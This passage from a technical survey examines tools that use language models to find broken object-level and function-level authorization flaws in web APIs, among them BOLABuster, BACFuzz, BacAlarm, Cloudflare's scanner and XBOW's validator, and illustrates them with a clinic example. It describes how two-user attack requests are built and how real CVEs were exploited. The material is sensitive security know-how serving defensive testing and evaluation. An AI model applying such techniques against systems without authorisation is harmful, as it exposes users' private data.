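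BOLABuster then builds a dependency tree for each endpoint at risk. The endpoint to be tested is the root, and beneath each endpoint are the producers of the identifiers it needs. This is the tree for deleting a note:

```
DELETE /visits/{visit_id}/notes/{note_id}
├── POST /visits/{visit_id}/notes
│   └── POST /visits
├── GET /visits/{visit_id}
│   └── POST /visits
└── POST /visits
```

`GET /visits/{visit_id}` also returns the visit's ID, but a tester needs that ID to make the request. The code that builds the tree has to exclude such circular dependencies.

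Every route from the bottom of the tree to the root is an execution path, a sequence of requests that ends with the endpoint under test. The clinic's tree has three:

- Create a visit, add a note to it, then delete the note. This path works.
- Create a visit, read it, then delete one of its notes. This path fails, because a new visit has no notes and the response therefore contains no note number.
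- Create a visit, then delete a note. This path fails too, because no request has supplied a `note_id`.

Unit 42 do not explain how BOLABuster handles a path that supplies only some of the identifiers. They also do not mention a language model at this stage, and an ordinary program could build the tree once it had the links. But according to the conference programme, AI groups related endpoints and generates the test plan, so the model may have helped build the tree.

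### Writing the two-user script

A language model turns each execution path into a bash script, a file of commands a computer can run. The script logs in at least two users, prepares the data as the owner and sends the final request as the attacker.

| Step | User | Request | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lena | Log in | Lena's token |
| 2 | Omar | Log in | Omar's token |
| 3 | Lena | `POST /visits` with a date and a reason | 201 and a visit number, say 431 |
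| 4 | Lena | `POST /visits/431/notes` with some text | 201 and a note number, say 12 |
| 5 | Omar | `DELETE /visits/431/notes/12` | 403 or 404 if the server checks ownership, a success code if it does not |

Nobody knows the numbers 431 and 12 in advance, so the script has to extract them from the responses and insert them into later requests. It also needs plausible values for everything else, such as a date when the clinic accepts bookings.

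As Unit 42 describes them, the scripts end with the attack and do not check whether Lena's note is still there. If it is, Lena should also try to delete it herself, to show that the request was well formed. Without that attempt, a faulty script can make an insecure server look secure. For example, if the model swapped the two numbers, Omar would ask to delete note 431 on visit 12. The server would probably answer 404, and the tool would conclude that the clinic protects its notes.

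### Running the tests and checking the verdicts

Fixed code registers the users, logs them in and renews their tokens when they expire. It also orders the tests so that updates and deletions run last. In the clinic, Omar would first try to read Lena's visit, then to book a visit in her name and add a note to an existing one, and finally to delete a note.

Every request except the last is meant to succeed. Ideally, the server's response to the last request then depends only on whether the server checks who sent it.

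The model flags endpoints as vulnerable based on the logs. People at Unit 42 then checked each flagged endpoint and assessed how serious the flaw was. They considered this step essential and reported that human feedback consistently improved the model's accuracy, but gave no figures. Checking flagged endpoints removes false alarms but cannot catch flaws in endpoints the model did not flag. Unit 42 does not mention reviewing those.

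### How errors accumulate

An endpoint gets a valid test only if all the preparatory stages go right. As an illustration, suppose that choosing the endpoint, linking it to its producers, finding a working path and writing the script each go right 90% of the time, and that the errors are independent. The chance that all four go right is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

so about 66% of endpoints get a valid test. If ten endpoints have a flaw, the tool can expect to test six or seven of them properly, and even a perfect judge of the responses could not find the rest. At 95% per stage the result would be 81%, and at 99% it would be 96%. All of these percentages are invented, since Unit 42 published no accuracy figures for the individual stages.

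Having several paths to the same endpoint raises the chance of success. Suppose the tool has correctly chosen an endpoint that it can reach by two paths. Each path has a 0.9³, or about 73%, chance of being valid, so the chance that at least one is valid is 1 − 0.27², or about 93%. Multiplying by the 90% chance of choosing the endpoint correctly gives 83%, compared with 66% for a single path. The actual gain would usually be smaller, because paths to one endpoint often share a link. Every path in the clinic's tree begins with `POST /visits`, so a mistake in that request would invalidate all of them.

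A tool can also detect and repair some errors. If Lena's request to create a visit returns a 400, something is wrong with the script, and the tool can prompt the model for a new version. But a malformed attack in the last step is harder to notice, because it is the only request that a secure server should refuse even when it is correctly formed.

### The bugs credited to BOLABuster

Unit 42 credit BOLABuster with 17 entries in the CVE catalogue: 15 in Easy!Appointments, one in Grafana and one in Harbor.

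Easy!Appointments is an open-source program that businesses use to manage bookings. Unit 42 tested it in 2023 and reported the flaws that August, and a fix reached the production version in July 2024. Nine of the 15 entries each cover reading, changing and deleting one type of object, such as an appointment or a customer, by its identifier. The other six cover creating objects. Nine of the flaws score above 9 on CVSS, a standard severity scale that runs up to 10.

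In one test, the researchers created an appointment as an administrator, then changed its time, location and participants as a secretary. Secretaries should organise work only for the providers assigned to them. The website gives them no way to change other people's appointments, but the API accepted the request. A crawler exploring the site as a secretary would have found no button for this change, but a specification lists the endpoint whether or not any page uses it.

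The 15 flaws were easier to find than their number suggests. Unit 42 attribute them to a server that did too little to check callers' identities, which left most of its endpoints vulnerable. Almost any well-formed two-user test would therefore have exposed a flaw, and a tool that prepared valid tests for only two thirds of the endpoints would still have found many.

Unit 42 also call all 15 flaws BOLA, although some are failures to restrict a function to a role. The clearest case is `POST /admins`, which let a user with few privileges create an administrator. This request doesn't act on an existing object, so BFLA is the more accurate name. BOLABuster may have selected the endpoint because a request to create an account usually contains a username or an email address, and Unit 42 count both as identifying parameters.

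The flaw in Grafana, a widely used program for displaying data, shows that the choice of accounts can determine whether a test finds a vulnerability. Grafana lets users save a snapshot of a dashboard and share it through a link that contains a key. Unit 42 found that someone outside an organisation could delete its snapshots if they had the key, but an attacker inside the organisation could not. A test with two colleagues' accounts would therefore have missed the flaw. Unit 42 did not mention an AI tool in their first article on this flaw, but they credited BOLABuster in later ones.

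While developing BOLABuster, Unit 42 came across a flaw in Harbor that let the Maintainer role change project settings reserved for administrators. A Maintainer could make a private project public or turn off its mandatory vulnerability scans. Unit 42 confirmed the flaw by hand, using valid setting names from Harbor's source code, which BOLABuster does not read. As in Easy!Appointments, the website blocked the change but the API allowed it.

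These are real bugs, and the developers of all three programs fixed them, but finding them does not show how well the method works in general. In their article on BOLABuster, Unit 42 did not report how many applications they tried, how many of the model's alarms were false, how many flaws it missed or how it compared with other tools.

Chen and Mazon's talk partly fills the gap. They tested BOLABuster on three open-source projects with known BOLA flaws, and it found every vulnerable endpoint, while RESTler with its default settings found none. BOLABuster needed, on average, less than 1% as many requests as RESTler. The BSides Las Vegas programme entry for the talk does not include the projects' names, the number of flaws or a false alarm rate. The default settings also make RESTler a weak baseline. RESTler can apply its rule about other users' objects only if the tester supplies a second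 login, and the entry does not mention whether Chen and Mazon did so.

The two researchers reported that BOLABuster depended heavily on the quality of the specification, including whether developers had recorded which paths require a login and which parameters are mandatory. They also found the best models too expensive for testing at scale. They advised against using a model for any task that a simple rule can solve, because its output is less precise and sometimes false.

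Cost has since become less of an obstacle, at least for small tasks. In 2026, de Melo and Campelo reported in *DAST-AI* spending $0.000037 per endpoint to have Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash assess an API's responses, a much smaller task than planning and writing a chain of requests.

### Karate-BOLA-Guard

In *LLM-Driven, Self-Improving Framework for Security Test Automation*, Pasca, Delinschi and colleagues (2025) used small models that an organisation can run on its own hardware. Their tool, Karate-BOLA-Guard, writes tests for Karate, an open-source framework in which tests are written as near-English steps. These tests are easier to review than a bash script, and a development team can rerun them after every change to the software.

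The tool uses retrieval-augmented generation. Before the model writes a test, a program searches a vector database for related material and adds it to the model's instructions. A vector database stores each passage as a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings have similar lists. Pasca and colleagues also built a feedback loop that revises the tests using earlier results, vulnerability reports and changes to the specification. In principle, such a loop can repair some of the errors that accumulate in a single pass. For example, if `POST /visits` fails because the model chose a date in the past, the next version of the test can use a future date.

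Pasca and colleagues began with three deliberately vulnerable APIs (VAmPI, crAPI and Juice Shop), then moved on to 15 production APIs from fields such as social media, finance and transport. Their main results are scores, apparently out of five, for the accuracy and interoperability of the framework's output. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, scored 3.1 to 3.4 for accuracy and 3.7 to 4.3 for interoperability.

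It took 144 seconds on average with a graphics processor. Two other small models, Phi-3 Mini and Mistral, took about half as long, at 70 and 72 seconds. An ordinary processor was 20 to 25 times slower. Llama 3 8B also processed the most text, about 36,600 tokens per session, compared with 31,000 for Phi-3 Mini and 25,200 for Mistral. (A token in this sense is a word or a fragment of one, and has nothing to do with logins.)

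These numbers show that small models can produce usable tests in a minute or two, but they don't measure how many flaws the tests find. Instagram's API received an accuracy score of 4.3, one of the highest, while VAmPI, which contains planted vulnerabilities, received 3.6. Counting the planted flaws that the tests found and the false alarms they raised would have been more informative than a quality score.

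The same group built a related framework, KRTLLM, around a version of Mistral-7B with extra training for this task. De Melo and Campelo note that KRTLLM uses the model only to generate requests and checks the responses with conventional rules.

Their own tool, DAST-AI, also has a model write test values, but the model guesses likely identifiers, such as consecutive numbers, instead of getting them from a producer. Guessing can work if an application numbers its objects 1, 2, 3, but not if it gives them long random identifiers. DAST-AI also sends its requests without logging in, so it does not perform two-user tests.

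### Snyk and Cloudflare

By 2026 two companies were selling two-user tests based on language models as part of larger products. The security company Snyk added BOLA detection for OpenAPI targets to its scanner, Snyk API & Web. In the announcement, *Secure your OpenAPI targets against BOLA vulnerabilities with Snyk API & Web*, Pascoal writes that large language models detect the unauthorized access, but does not specify whether the model chooses endpoints, links them, writes requests or judges responses. Pascoal also gives no measured results.

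According to Snyk's *Test BOLA vulnerabilities* documentation, the customer must give the scanner logins for two users, the second of whom acts as the attacker. To reduce false positives, the attacker's privileges must be no higher than the first user's, and the attacker must have no right to the first user's data. Snyk also recommends that the first user already own a variety of private objects, which suggests that the scanner relies at least partly on existing data.

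Cloudflare's *New BOLA Vulnerability Detection for API Shield* (2025) describes a feature, introduced in November 2025, that looks for BOLA attacks in a customer's traffic. Because this method is passive, it cannot find anything in an application that nobody is using yet, such as one still in development. Cloudflare's active scanner, released in open beta in 2026, sends its own requests.

Cloudflare runs gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, on its own network. According to Cosgrove and colleagues, the model matches the data that one endpoint returns with the data that another needs, and invents realistic values where the specification leaves gaps. It outputs a call graph, a map of all the endpoints and the dependencies between them, in a fixed format that a program can read.

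Ordinary code handles the remaining steps. It starts with requests that need little or no earlier data, such as creating an order, and follows the dependencies from one endpoint to the next. At each step it attaches the login of either the owner or the attacker. If the attacker reads, changes or deletes something that belongs to the owner, the scanner reports a vulnerability.

The model therefore does less than in BOLABuster, where it also writes the scripts and interprets the logs. This fits Chen and Mazon's advice to leave simple tasks to simple code. A program can check the call graph before sending any requests, for example to make sure that every endpoint in it exists. It can also rerun the same plan after a repair without calling the model again.

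Cloudflare's documentation, *Configure Vulnerability Scanner via the API*, includes a sample report with three steps. The owner creates an order, and the attacker requests the list of orders and then tries to delete the owner's order. The server accepts the deletion, so the scanner marks that step as an error and gives the whole test the verdict "warning". DAST-AI would be very unlikely to guess the order's long random identifier.

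Both companies leave it largely to the customer to determine who owns what, by choosing two accounts that should not have access to each other's data. At the clinic, Lena and Omar would be a good choice, but Lena and Ruth would produce false alarms. The choice also limits what the scanner can find, because some bugs, like the flaw in Grafana, appear only between users with a particular relationship, and a single pair of accounts covers only one.

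Cosgrove and colleagues state that models like gpt-oss-120b can reliably match dependencies, but they support this with an example rather than a measurement. Cloudflare has given no figures for flaws found, flaws missed or false alarms. As of August 2026, the scanner was available only to enterprise customers of Cloudflare's API security product.

According to the documentation, the model can process at most 128,000 tokens at a time, which Cloudflare estimates corresponds to a specification of 40 to 60 kilobytes. Customers with larger files may have to split them. Cloudflare recommends splitting by use case, which may also make the scan more thorough. A producer and its consumer need to stay in the same file. If the clinic put `POST /visits` in one file and the endpoints for notes in another, the scanner couldn't create the visit it needs to test the notes.

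## How does a language model learn roles and ownership from recorded traffic?

The clinic's specification lists `GET /patients` but does not show who may call it. A recording of Ruth and Omar using the application gives part of the answer. Ruth's browser requests the list of patients and Omar's never does, which suggests that the list is for staff. Ruth's pages contain every visit number while Omar's contain only 418, which suggests that patients see only their own visits.

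Recorded requests are also known to work. They contain valid dates, correctly nested data and the hidden fields that a web page adds to a form, all of which a tool working from a specification has to guess. They may include endpoints that the developers forgot to document.

However, a recording leaves out every function that nobody used, such as a page for merging duplicate patient records that Ruth needs twice a year. It also leaves out rights that nobody exercised. If Omar has never written a note, he has never deleted one, so his traffic looks the same whether or not patients may delete notes. A program that treats every successful request as permitted can also infer rights that users don't have. If Omar has already opened Lena's visit through a flaw, the program will conclude that he is allowed to open it.

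Knowing an object's owner is not enough to determine who may access it either. *BACGUARD* (Ndebugre, 2026) describes a guard that blocks forbidden requests to a running application. The guard can infer which endpoints are restricted from each role's traffic, but it takes ownership from the links between database tables. In a small test with shared objects, a rule that admitted only owners blocked three of five legitimate requests. Once the guard had the right facts about users and objects, it needed no language model to decide which test requests to allow.

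### How BACFuzz labels requests

In *BACFuzz* (2025), Dharmaadi, Alhanahnah and colleagues describe a fuzzer for PHP web applications. BACFuzz does grey-box testing, which means it sends requests from outside but also records the application's database queries, so the tester must run the application on a server they control.

Dharmaadi and colleagues began by studying 15 published access-control flaws in open-source PHP software. One was in a WordPress shop plugin installed on about 20,000 sites. Its customer details form included a hidden customer number, and a shop manager who changed that number could overwrite an administrator's email address and then take over the account. The researchers call such values system-generated, because the page supplies them and users never type them, and concluded that access-control attacks typically alter them.

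BACFuzz works as follows.

1. **It crawls the application once per role.** The tester supplies an account for each role, and BACFuzz also crawls as a visitor who has not logged in. It follows links, fills in forms, clicks buttons and saves each request that the server accepts.
2. **It labels the requests.** Each request gets the name of every role whose crawl produced it. Two requests count as the same if they have the same address, method and parameter names, even if the values differ. BACFuzz labels the values too, in a separate collection.
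3. **It separates typed values from system-generated ones.** The crawler includes a known piece of text in everything it types. Any value without that text must have come from the page.
4. **It asks a language model which fields are reference parameters.** They may point to functions as well as objects.
5. **It attacks with a less privileged account.** If a request lacks that account's role label, BACFuzz sends it anyway, to test for BFLA. If the request has the label, BACFuzz tests for BOLA by replacing a reference value with one it saw elsewhere.
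6. **It checks the database queries.** A forbidden value in a query that changes data suggests that the server carried out the request.

The prompt in step 4 contains a single request, with its method, address and body, and an instruction to list the names of fields that might refer to restricted objects and of fields that are reference IDs. The model should ignore ordinary data and security tokens, take nested values apart, and give no explanation.

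The language model in BACFuzz only picks out the request fields worth changing. It does not learn roles or ownership, because its prompt leaves out which role sent the request and which identifiers were shown to other roles. Ordinary code gets the roles from the crawl and infers access to objects by comparing the values shown to each role.

### One request from the clinic

The clinic's form for changing a phone number misled scanners that compare responses, because the server overwrote Lena's number and then replied with Omar's profile. Suppose that Ruth can use the same form to correct any patient's number. BACFuzz crawls once as Ruth and once as Omar, and Omar's crawl produces this request:

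```
POST /profile
action=change_phone&patient_id=32&phone=5550142&lang=en&form_token=9f2c71
```

The crawler begins every phone number it enters with 555, which marks this one as crawler input. The page supplied the other four values. The model's answer and a few fixed rules then sort the fields.

| Field | Origin | Classification | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| `action` | Page | Reference parameter | Swap for another text value |
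| `patient_id` | Page | Reference parameter | Swap for another number |
| `phone` | Crawler | Less important | Sometimes replace with random data |
| `lang` | Page | Less important | Sometimes replace with random data |
| `form_token` | Page | Security measure | Never select for mutation |

Both crawls produced this request, so BACFuzz tests it for BOLA. Ruth's crawl also contained 31, which is Lena's patient number, and 33, which belongs to somebody else. BACFuzz logs in as Omar, replaces 32 with 31 and sends the request. The server then runs this query:

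```
UPDATE patients SET phone = '5550142' WHERE id = 31
```

BACFuzz flags a possible BOLA flaw because the substituted value appears in the WHERE clause, which selects the rows to change, and has not been shown to Omar's role. Pages can change during a test, so BACFuzz reopens the form as Omar and checks that 31 is still absent. It then repeats the attack with other values, such as 33, to rule out a coincidence. The misleading reply does not affect this finding because the evidence comes from the database.

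BACFuzz sorts reference values only by whether they start with a digit, so it may put visit number 417 into `patient_id` and waste a request. BOLABuster avoids this by working out which endpoint produces each kind of identifier, but it relies more on the model.

BACFuzz also sorts values by role rather than by user. It has Lena's number in this example only because Ruth's pages contain it. If no other role's pages showed patient numbers, a crawl with one patient account would give BACFuzz nothing to substitute.

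For BFLA, suppose that Ruth's page has a button for deleting a patient's account, and only her crawl produces that request. BACFuzz sends the request with Omar's login and his own form token. It reports a flaw if a value from the request appears in a query that changes data and Omar's page offers no way to send the request.

This rule treats the interface as the access policy, so anything a page doesn't show to a role counts as forbidden for that role. That assumption fits the flaws Unit 42 found in Easy!Appointments and Harbor, where the website didn't offer a function that the API still allowed. It fails if the developers show patients a button meant for staff, because BACFuzz would then label the request as normal for patients and would not test it for BFLA.

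The database check can also report flaws that don't exist. Some developers put the ownership check inside the query, for example `WHERE id = 31 AND login = 'omar'`. No row matches both conditions, so Lena's data don't change. But 31 still appears in the WHERE clause, so BACFuzz would report a flaw under its published rules. BACScan would avoid this mistake because it checks whether the victim's data changed.

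### Known bugs, new bugs and false alarms

Dharmaadi and colleagues used the language model DeepSeek-V3. They allowed up to 24 hours of crawling per application and then 24 hours of fuzzing, and averaged the results of three runs. The longest crawl took a little over four hours.

The paper reports 20 applications, but the results cover 17 different programs. The paper counts each of the 15 published flaws as a separate application, although three programs have two flaws each. Two of the 17 programs are deliberately vulnerable training applications with one known bug each. Three others, OpenCart, Zen Cart and phpBB, had no known bug in the test. The researchers included them because an earlier source-code analysis had found no bugs in them.

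BACFuzz found 16 of the 17 known bugs, all within the first seven minutes of fuzzing. It also found 26 that the researchers judged to be new bugs. They had reported these to the developers, who had not yet confirmed them.

The paper describes the false positive rate as low but does not state it. Its results table lists 14 false positives, all in large applications.

| Size of application | Programs | New bugs | False positives | Precision on new reports |
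|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 159,000 lines of code | 11 | 19 | 0 | 100% |
| 188,000 lines or more | 6 | 7 | 14 | 33% |
| All | 17 | 26 | 14 | 65% |

Counting the 16 known bugs as correct reports raises the overall precision to 75%. "Low" fairly describes the false positive rate for the smaller programs, many of which are simple administration systems for things like library cards or staff records. In the large programs, two out of three new reports were false. Simple Machines Forum (SMF) accounted for eight of the false positives, the online shop PrestaShop for three, WordPress with its shop plugins for two and OpenCart for one. Users of BACFuzz on a large application will probably have to check its reports by hand.

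The researchers identified two causes of false alarms, one of which is coincidence. In OpenCart, BACFuzz put a 0 into a field, and an unrelated query for clearing out shopping carts happened to contain a 0. When BACFuzz repeated the test with a 1, the same query also contained a 1. Small numbers are common in database queries, so repeating the test does not always rule out coincidence.

The other cause is that the application changes during the test. In SMF, a user could see one discussion topic during the crawl. While fuzzing, BACFuzz created a second topic for that user and then edited it. The user was allowed to edit it, but the new topic was missing from the values recorded earlier, so BACFuzz reported a violation.

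Large applications often log each request, including the ones they refuse. The logging query contains the attacker's values, so a correct refusal looks like a successful attack. To avoid such false alarms, Dharmaadi and colleagues manually excluded log tables in SMF and a table of connections in PrestaShop, which they acknowledge requires some knowledge of the application.

The one bug BACFuzz missed was in PrestaShop, where a user with few privileges could disable a module. BACFuzz sent the module's name, but the server looked up the module's internal number, 64, and used that in the query that changed the database. The attack succeeded, but BACFuzz didn't detect it because the name it had sent wasn't in that query. BACFuzz could miss bugs in the same way in any application that translates public names into internal numbers.

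### How much the model contributes

The experiments do not show how much the language model helps BACFuzz, because they include no run without one. The paper also does not report how often DeepSeek-V3 chose the right fields.

Their list of the 15 published flaws suggests that a simple rule, selecting system-generated fields whose names end in "id", would have picked the right field in most cases. In 12 of the flaws, the name of the vulnerable parameter ends in "id". Of the other three parameters, one is an email address, one has a name that means "delete", and one is part of the web address. The rule would also have picked some useless fields, as similar rules by El Hajj Chehade and colleagues did on live websites.

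Ten of the 16 known bugs that BACFuzz found were BFLA. In those cases the role labels had already identified the forbidden request, so the choice of fields mattered less. The model is probably most useful for the other six, which were BOLA, and for applications with less obvious field names.

Dharmaadi and colleagues did not compare BACFuzz with Burp Suite or ZAP, another widely used security scanner, arguing that these tools need manual configuration and were not designed for fully automatic tests of access to objects. But Liu and colleagues ran Burp Suite with Autorize automatically when they evaluated BACScan, so a comparison was feasible. Without one, it is unclear how many of BACFuzz's 26 new bugs a replay tool would have found.

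BACFuzz cannot detect read violations, because it only examines queries that change data. Omar could open Lena's visit or list all patients without triggering an alarm. Checking read queries as well would be difficult, since an application may fetch an object to check whether the user is allowed to see it. BACFuzz also does not cover flaws that appear only after a particular series of actions, or permissions that depend on something other than a role.

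### Using a model to write attack traffic

In *BacAlarm* (2025), Yang, Zhang and colleagues use recorded traffic for a different purpose. Their system monitors an application in use and raises an alarm when a series of requests looks like an attack. Training it required examples of attacks, which are rare in ordinary logs and hard to collect without exposing people's data, so the researchers had a language model write them.

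A program first replaces identifiers in the application's logs with placeholders and compiles a catalogue of endpoints. The model, DeepSeek-R1, then imitates either an honest user or an attacker, chosen at random. It describes what that person wants to do, such as updating a profile. A search of the catalogue finds suitable endpoints, and the model writes a sequence of requests.

Ordinary code sends the requests to the application and filters the results. An honest request must return a 200. An attack may return a 200, a 401 or a 403, because a refused attack is still an attack. Requests that fail for other reasons, such as a wrong address, are useless for training. The researchers generated 500 sequences for each application.

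The labels "honest" and "attack" come from the task the model was given, not from a known access policy. DeepSeek-R1 could therefore generate a patient's deletion of their own note as an attack even if the application permits it. The server would return a 200, the filter would accept the request, and the detector would learn from a mislabeled example.

The detector itself does not use a large language model. It combines decision trees with a small neural network, using features such as the number of different addresses, the mix of status codes and how unusual the order of requests is. The score for unusual order is

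S = Σ sₜ · e^(t/T) / Σ e^(t/T), where sₜ = −log P(request t | earlier requests)

Here *T* is the number of requests in the sequence. A request that rarely follows the earlier ones has a low probability and therefore a high *sₜ*. Later requests have more weight because, the researchers argue, a user's intention becomes clearer as the session goes on. In a long sequence, the last request has about 2.7 times the weight of the first.

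Yang and colleagues tested BacAlarm on eight groups of endpoints from HumHub, a social network platform, and Memos, a note-taking program. Its average F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 81.6% on all attempted violations and 82.9% on those that got past the application's own defences. This was about 21 percentage points better on average than the next-best method for each group. On one Memos group, however, an older detector called BACAD scored 95.8% and BacAlarm 76.5%.

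Removing the filter on the model's output lowered the F1 score from 84% to 71% on HumHub and from 78% to 31% on Memos. Training on manually produced traffic gave better results than training on simulated traffic, with scores of 91% and 90%. But this comparison favours the manual traffic, because the same flaws appeared in both the training and the test data.

The known flaws behind the test data also differ from the clinic's. In both HumHub and Memos, an attacker could plant a script that ran in another user's browser, and in HumHub the script could steal the cookie that keeps the user logged in. A server that receives a stolen cookie may apply its access rules correctly but mistake the attacker for that user. In Omar's case, the server identifies him correctly but doesn't check whether the visit is his.

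BacAlarm might not detect Omar, because he changes one digit in an otherwise normal session and gets a 200 response. On HumHub, one of the most informative features was the pattern of 403 responses, which is better suited to detecting an attacker who makes many requests and is denied most of them.

### Learning permissions from several kinds of evidence

To detect Omar's single request, a monitor would need information about who may open visit 417. In *Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization*, Lin, Cheng and Mao (2026) try to learn this from traffic without a language model. Their prototype is a Python program with hand-set rules and thresholds.

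For each combination of user, object and action, the program records whether the evidence supports a permission. Suppose Lena books visit 417 and the server returns that number to her. This is evidence that she may read the visit, and the number appearing later in a list of her own visits would be further evidence. The program does not count evidence that she may read the visit as evidence that she may delete it.

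A successful request for the visit itself doesn't prove that the user has permission, because the server may have the flaw that the monitor is looking for. When Omar opens visit 417 and receives a 200, the program sets the result aside until independent evidence supports it. The program treats a refusal as evidence against permission, and it can also withdraw a permission or let it expire.

It combines the supporting evidence with the formula

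support = 1 − (1 − w₁)(1 − w₂)…

Each *w* is the weight of one independent source, between 0 and 1. In the experiment, the two main sources had weights of about 0.98 and 0.95, which gives a support of 0.999. The program confirms a permission if its support is at least 0.75 and comes from at least two independent sources. Several observations from the same response count as one source, so they cannot confirm a permission on their own.

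Lin and colleagues tested the program on 64,400 simulated requests, 11,600 of them unauthorized. It flagged all of the unauthorized requests (100% recall), but it also flagged about 17,800 legitimate ones (33.65%), so its precision was only 39.5%. It sent most of the flagged requests to review (43.74% of all requests) and blocked the rest (1.86%).

The perfect recall follows largely from the design of the simulation. Except where a permission was later withdrawn, no independent evidence supported the unauthorized requests, so the program could not confirm them, and it sends every unconfirmed request to review. The test did not include real applications, where a search page that returns too much could supply misleading evidence.

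With both safeguards in place, the program treated none of the initially forbidden combinations as permitted. When the researchers stopped grouping related observations, or stopped setting aside successful requests, it came to treat all of them as permitted.

The program flagged every request from users whose permission was supported by only one source, even when those users were legitimate. At the clinic, this could happen whenever Ruth booked a visit for Omar over the phone. The server would return the new visit's number to Ruth, so Omar's own list of visits would be the only evidence that he may open the visit. Accepting a single source reduced the share of legitimate requests flagged to 15.39%, but it would also allow one misleading list to make a forbidden request look permitted.

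## How does a tool decide that an access was forbidden?

A tool that reports broken access control has to establish that a request succeeded and that it should have been denied. Most of the oracles described so far mainly check whether the request succeeded. They compare responses, look for a changed page (BACScan), check the returned object's identifier (AuthProbe) or inspect database queries (BACFuzz). They rely on a simple assumption to decide whether the access was allowed, such as that a patient may never open another patient's records.

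The scanner ZAP reports separately whether it detected a request as authorized and whether the defined access rule allows it. In a sample alert, ZAP detected the request as unauthorized although the rule allowed access, so the server had refused a user it should have let in. The same four combinations of detected result and access rule are possible in the clinic.

| | Omar has permission | Omar has no permission |
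|---|---|---|
| The request succeeds | He reads his own visit | He reads Lena's visit, which is broken access control |
| The request fails | He cannot open his own visit, which is a fault but not a leak | He cannot open Lena's visit, so the check works |

ZAP can fill in the columns only if somebody has defined the rule. Newer tools ask a language model to supply it.

### The same response in different applications

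XBOW sells automated penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a customer's system. The company's *What Is Insecure Direct Object Reference (IDOR)* (2026) uses invented cases to show that the same request and response can be legitimate in one application and a serious vulnerability in another. A tool may therefore be unable to tell from the response alone whether an access was forbidden.

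| What the response shows | Correct if | A bug if |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague opens a document she did not write | The author has shared it with her | The author has since withdrawn the share |
| A visitor opens a member's profile | The site is a public forum | The site is a clinic, and the profile reveals that someone is a patient |
| A father opens his daughter's visit | The clinic gave him access as her parent | She is now an adult and his access should have ended |
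| A support agent opens a customer's order | The agent works for the shop that took the order | The order belongs to another shop that uses the same software |

Ndebugre describes a task in Kanboard, a project management program, that an administrator had created and shared with one of two other users. A rule that admitted only owners wrongly blocked that user. In the practice application crAPI, both a car's owner and the assigned mechanic may read a repair report, and the database links each of them to the report by a different route. Ndebugre's guard follows both routes. When the guard cannot determine what a relationship permits, it gives no verdict and leaves the decision to the application or a human reviewer.

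A tool can confirm an SQL injection bug by proving that the attack worked, because no application should let a visitor control how long its database waits. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025), a talk about XBOW's system, describes asking an AI agent for two requests, one that makes the database wait for one second and one that makes it wait for five. Ordinary code then repeats both requests and confirms the bug if the difference in response times matches the requested delays.

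XBOW promises in its documentation that its validated findings, which are those with a working attack, contain "no false positives". A timing test can support that promise for SQL injection, but a working attack for an IDOR shows only that the server returned the object, not that the access was forbidden.

### Adding a model to a replay tool

AutorizePro is a Burp Suite extension that adds an optional language model to the replay method of Autorize. Varshini explains in a usage guide on Kali Linux Tutorials that the tester sets it up like Autorize but also chooses a model and enters a key for it. The extension then also sends requests that meet certain conditions to the model and shows the model's output in a separate column.

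According to SourcePulse's *AutorizePro* page, the filter's conditions can include the status code, the length of the response and whether it is in JSON, the format most APIs use. Filtering saves money because the model doesn't have to read plain 403 responses. But it can also hide modification violations. If the clinic's server answers a successful deletion with an empty response, a filter that requires JSON would not send that request to the model.

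A model can correct some of the mistakes of a plain comparison. In the Juice Shop test where Autorize gave no definite result, a model could have recognized that each caller had received their own details. It could also have interpreted the Norwegian error message that led EvoMaster to the wrong result. It could have guessed that a shop's products are public and its baskets private, because that is true of nearly all shops.

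It would have much more trouble with Omar and his daughter, because two copies of visit 417, one sent to Lena and one to Omar, do not show that he is her father. A model that has only those copies must rely on what clinics usually do.

SourcePulse credits AutorizePro with significantly reducing false positives. Measuring the reduction would require running the tool on the same recorded traffic with and without the model, then checking both sets of reports by hand. The test would also have to count the real flaws that the model dismissed, because a model that dismissed everything would produce no false positives.

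### XBOW's two designs

*Getting to “Should I?”, Instead of “Can I?”* (Muñoz, 2026) describes how XBOW first tried to judge IDORs and then changed its approach. Muñoz once found an API that returned more data than seemed right, but there was no user interface, specification or clear documentation to show what was intended. Muñoz spent about an hour reading public documents and asking around before becoming reasonably confident about that one finding.

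In XBOW's first design, one agent looked for possible IDORs and a second, the validator, listed arguments for and against each being a real vulnerability, then decided. Muñoz writes that this worked better than expected, but the validator had no information about how the application was supposed to behave.

Suppose the agent reports that Omar can read the record of Lena's visit. The validator could classify this as a violation because medical records are private and Omar is not the patient, or as legitimate because clinics often give relatives access. Both reasons are sound, and more debate would not reveal which one applies to this clinic.

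In the second design, before any attack, agents log in under different roles, such as administrator, manager and ordinary user, browse the application normally and record what each role can and cannot do. XBOW combines these partial records into a description of who has access to what. The validator can then check whether a suspicious access fits what the agents observed for that role, whether it crosses a boundary between roles, and whether any role was supposed to have it. XBOW also added support for testing with several accounts.

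At the clinic, an agent logged in as Ruth would find every patient's visits, while one logged in as a patient would find only that patient's. The validator would now have a good reason to report Omar's access to Lena's visit and ignore Ruth's access to it. Muñoz reports that false positives dropped significantly but gives no figures for either design.

XBOW's published results for IDORs are two previously unknown flaws in Spree, open-source software for online shops. Both disclosed a customer's address to somebody else, and Spree has fixed them. Finding the flaws took several steps, but recognizing the access as forbidden was easy because hardly any shop would want to give a stranger a customer's address. The results therefore provide little evidence of how the validator handles shared or delegated access.

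*Comparing AI Application Security Testing Platforms*, by Carettoni and Trummer of the security consultancy Doyensec, counts false alarms from XBOW and its competitor Aikido, which paid for the study. In March and April 2026, they ran both companies' products on two open-source applications and checked every finding by hand. One of XBOW's 32 findings was false, as were two of Aikido's 51.

These numbers cover bugs of all kinds, most of which are easier to confirm than an IDOR. XBOW also accepted only one account per test at the time, so the study could not measure the benefit of comparing several users. Carettoni and Trummer disagreed with XBOW more often about severity, and changed the rating for 10 of its 31 real findings. They found that how serious a leak is depends heavily on what counts as sensitive in that application. Deciding whether an access was forbidden also depends heavily on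 this.

### Learning from what each role can do

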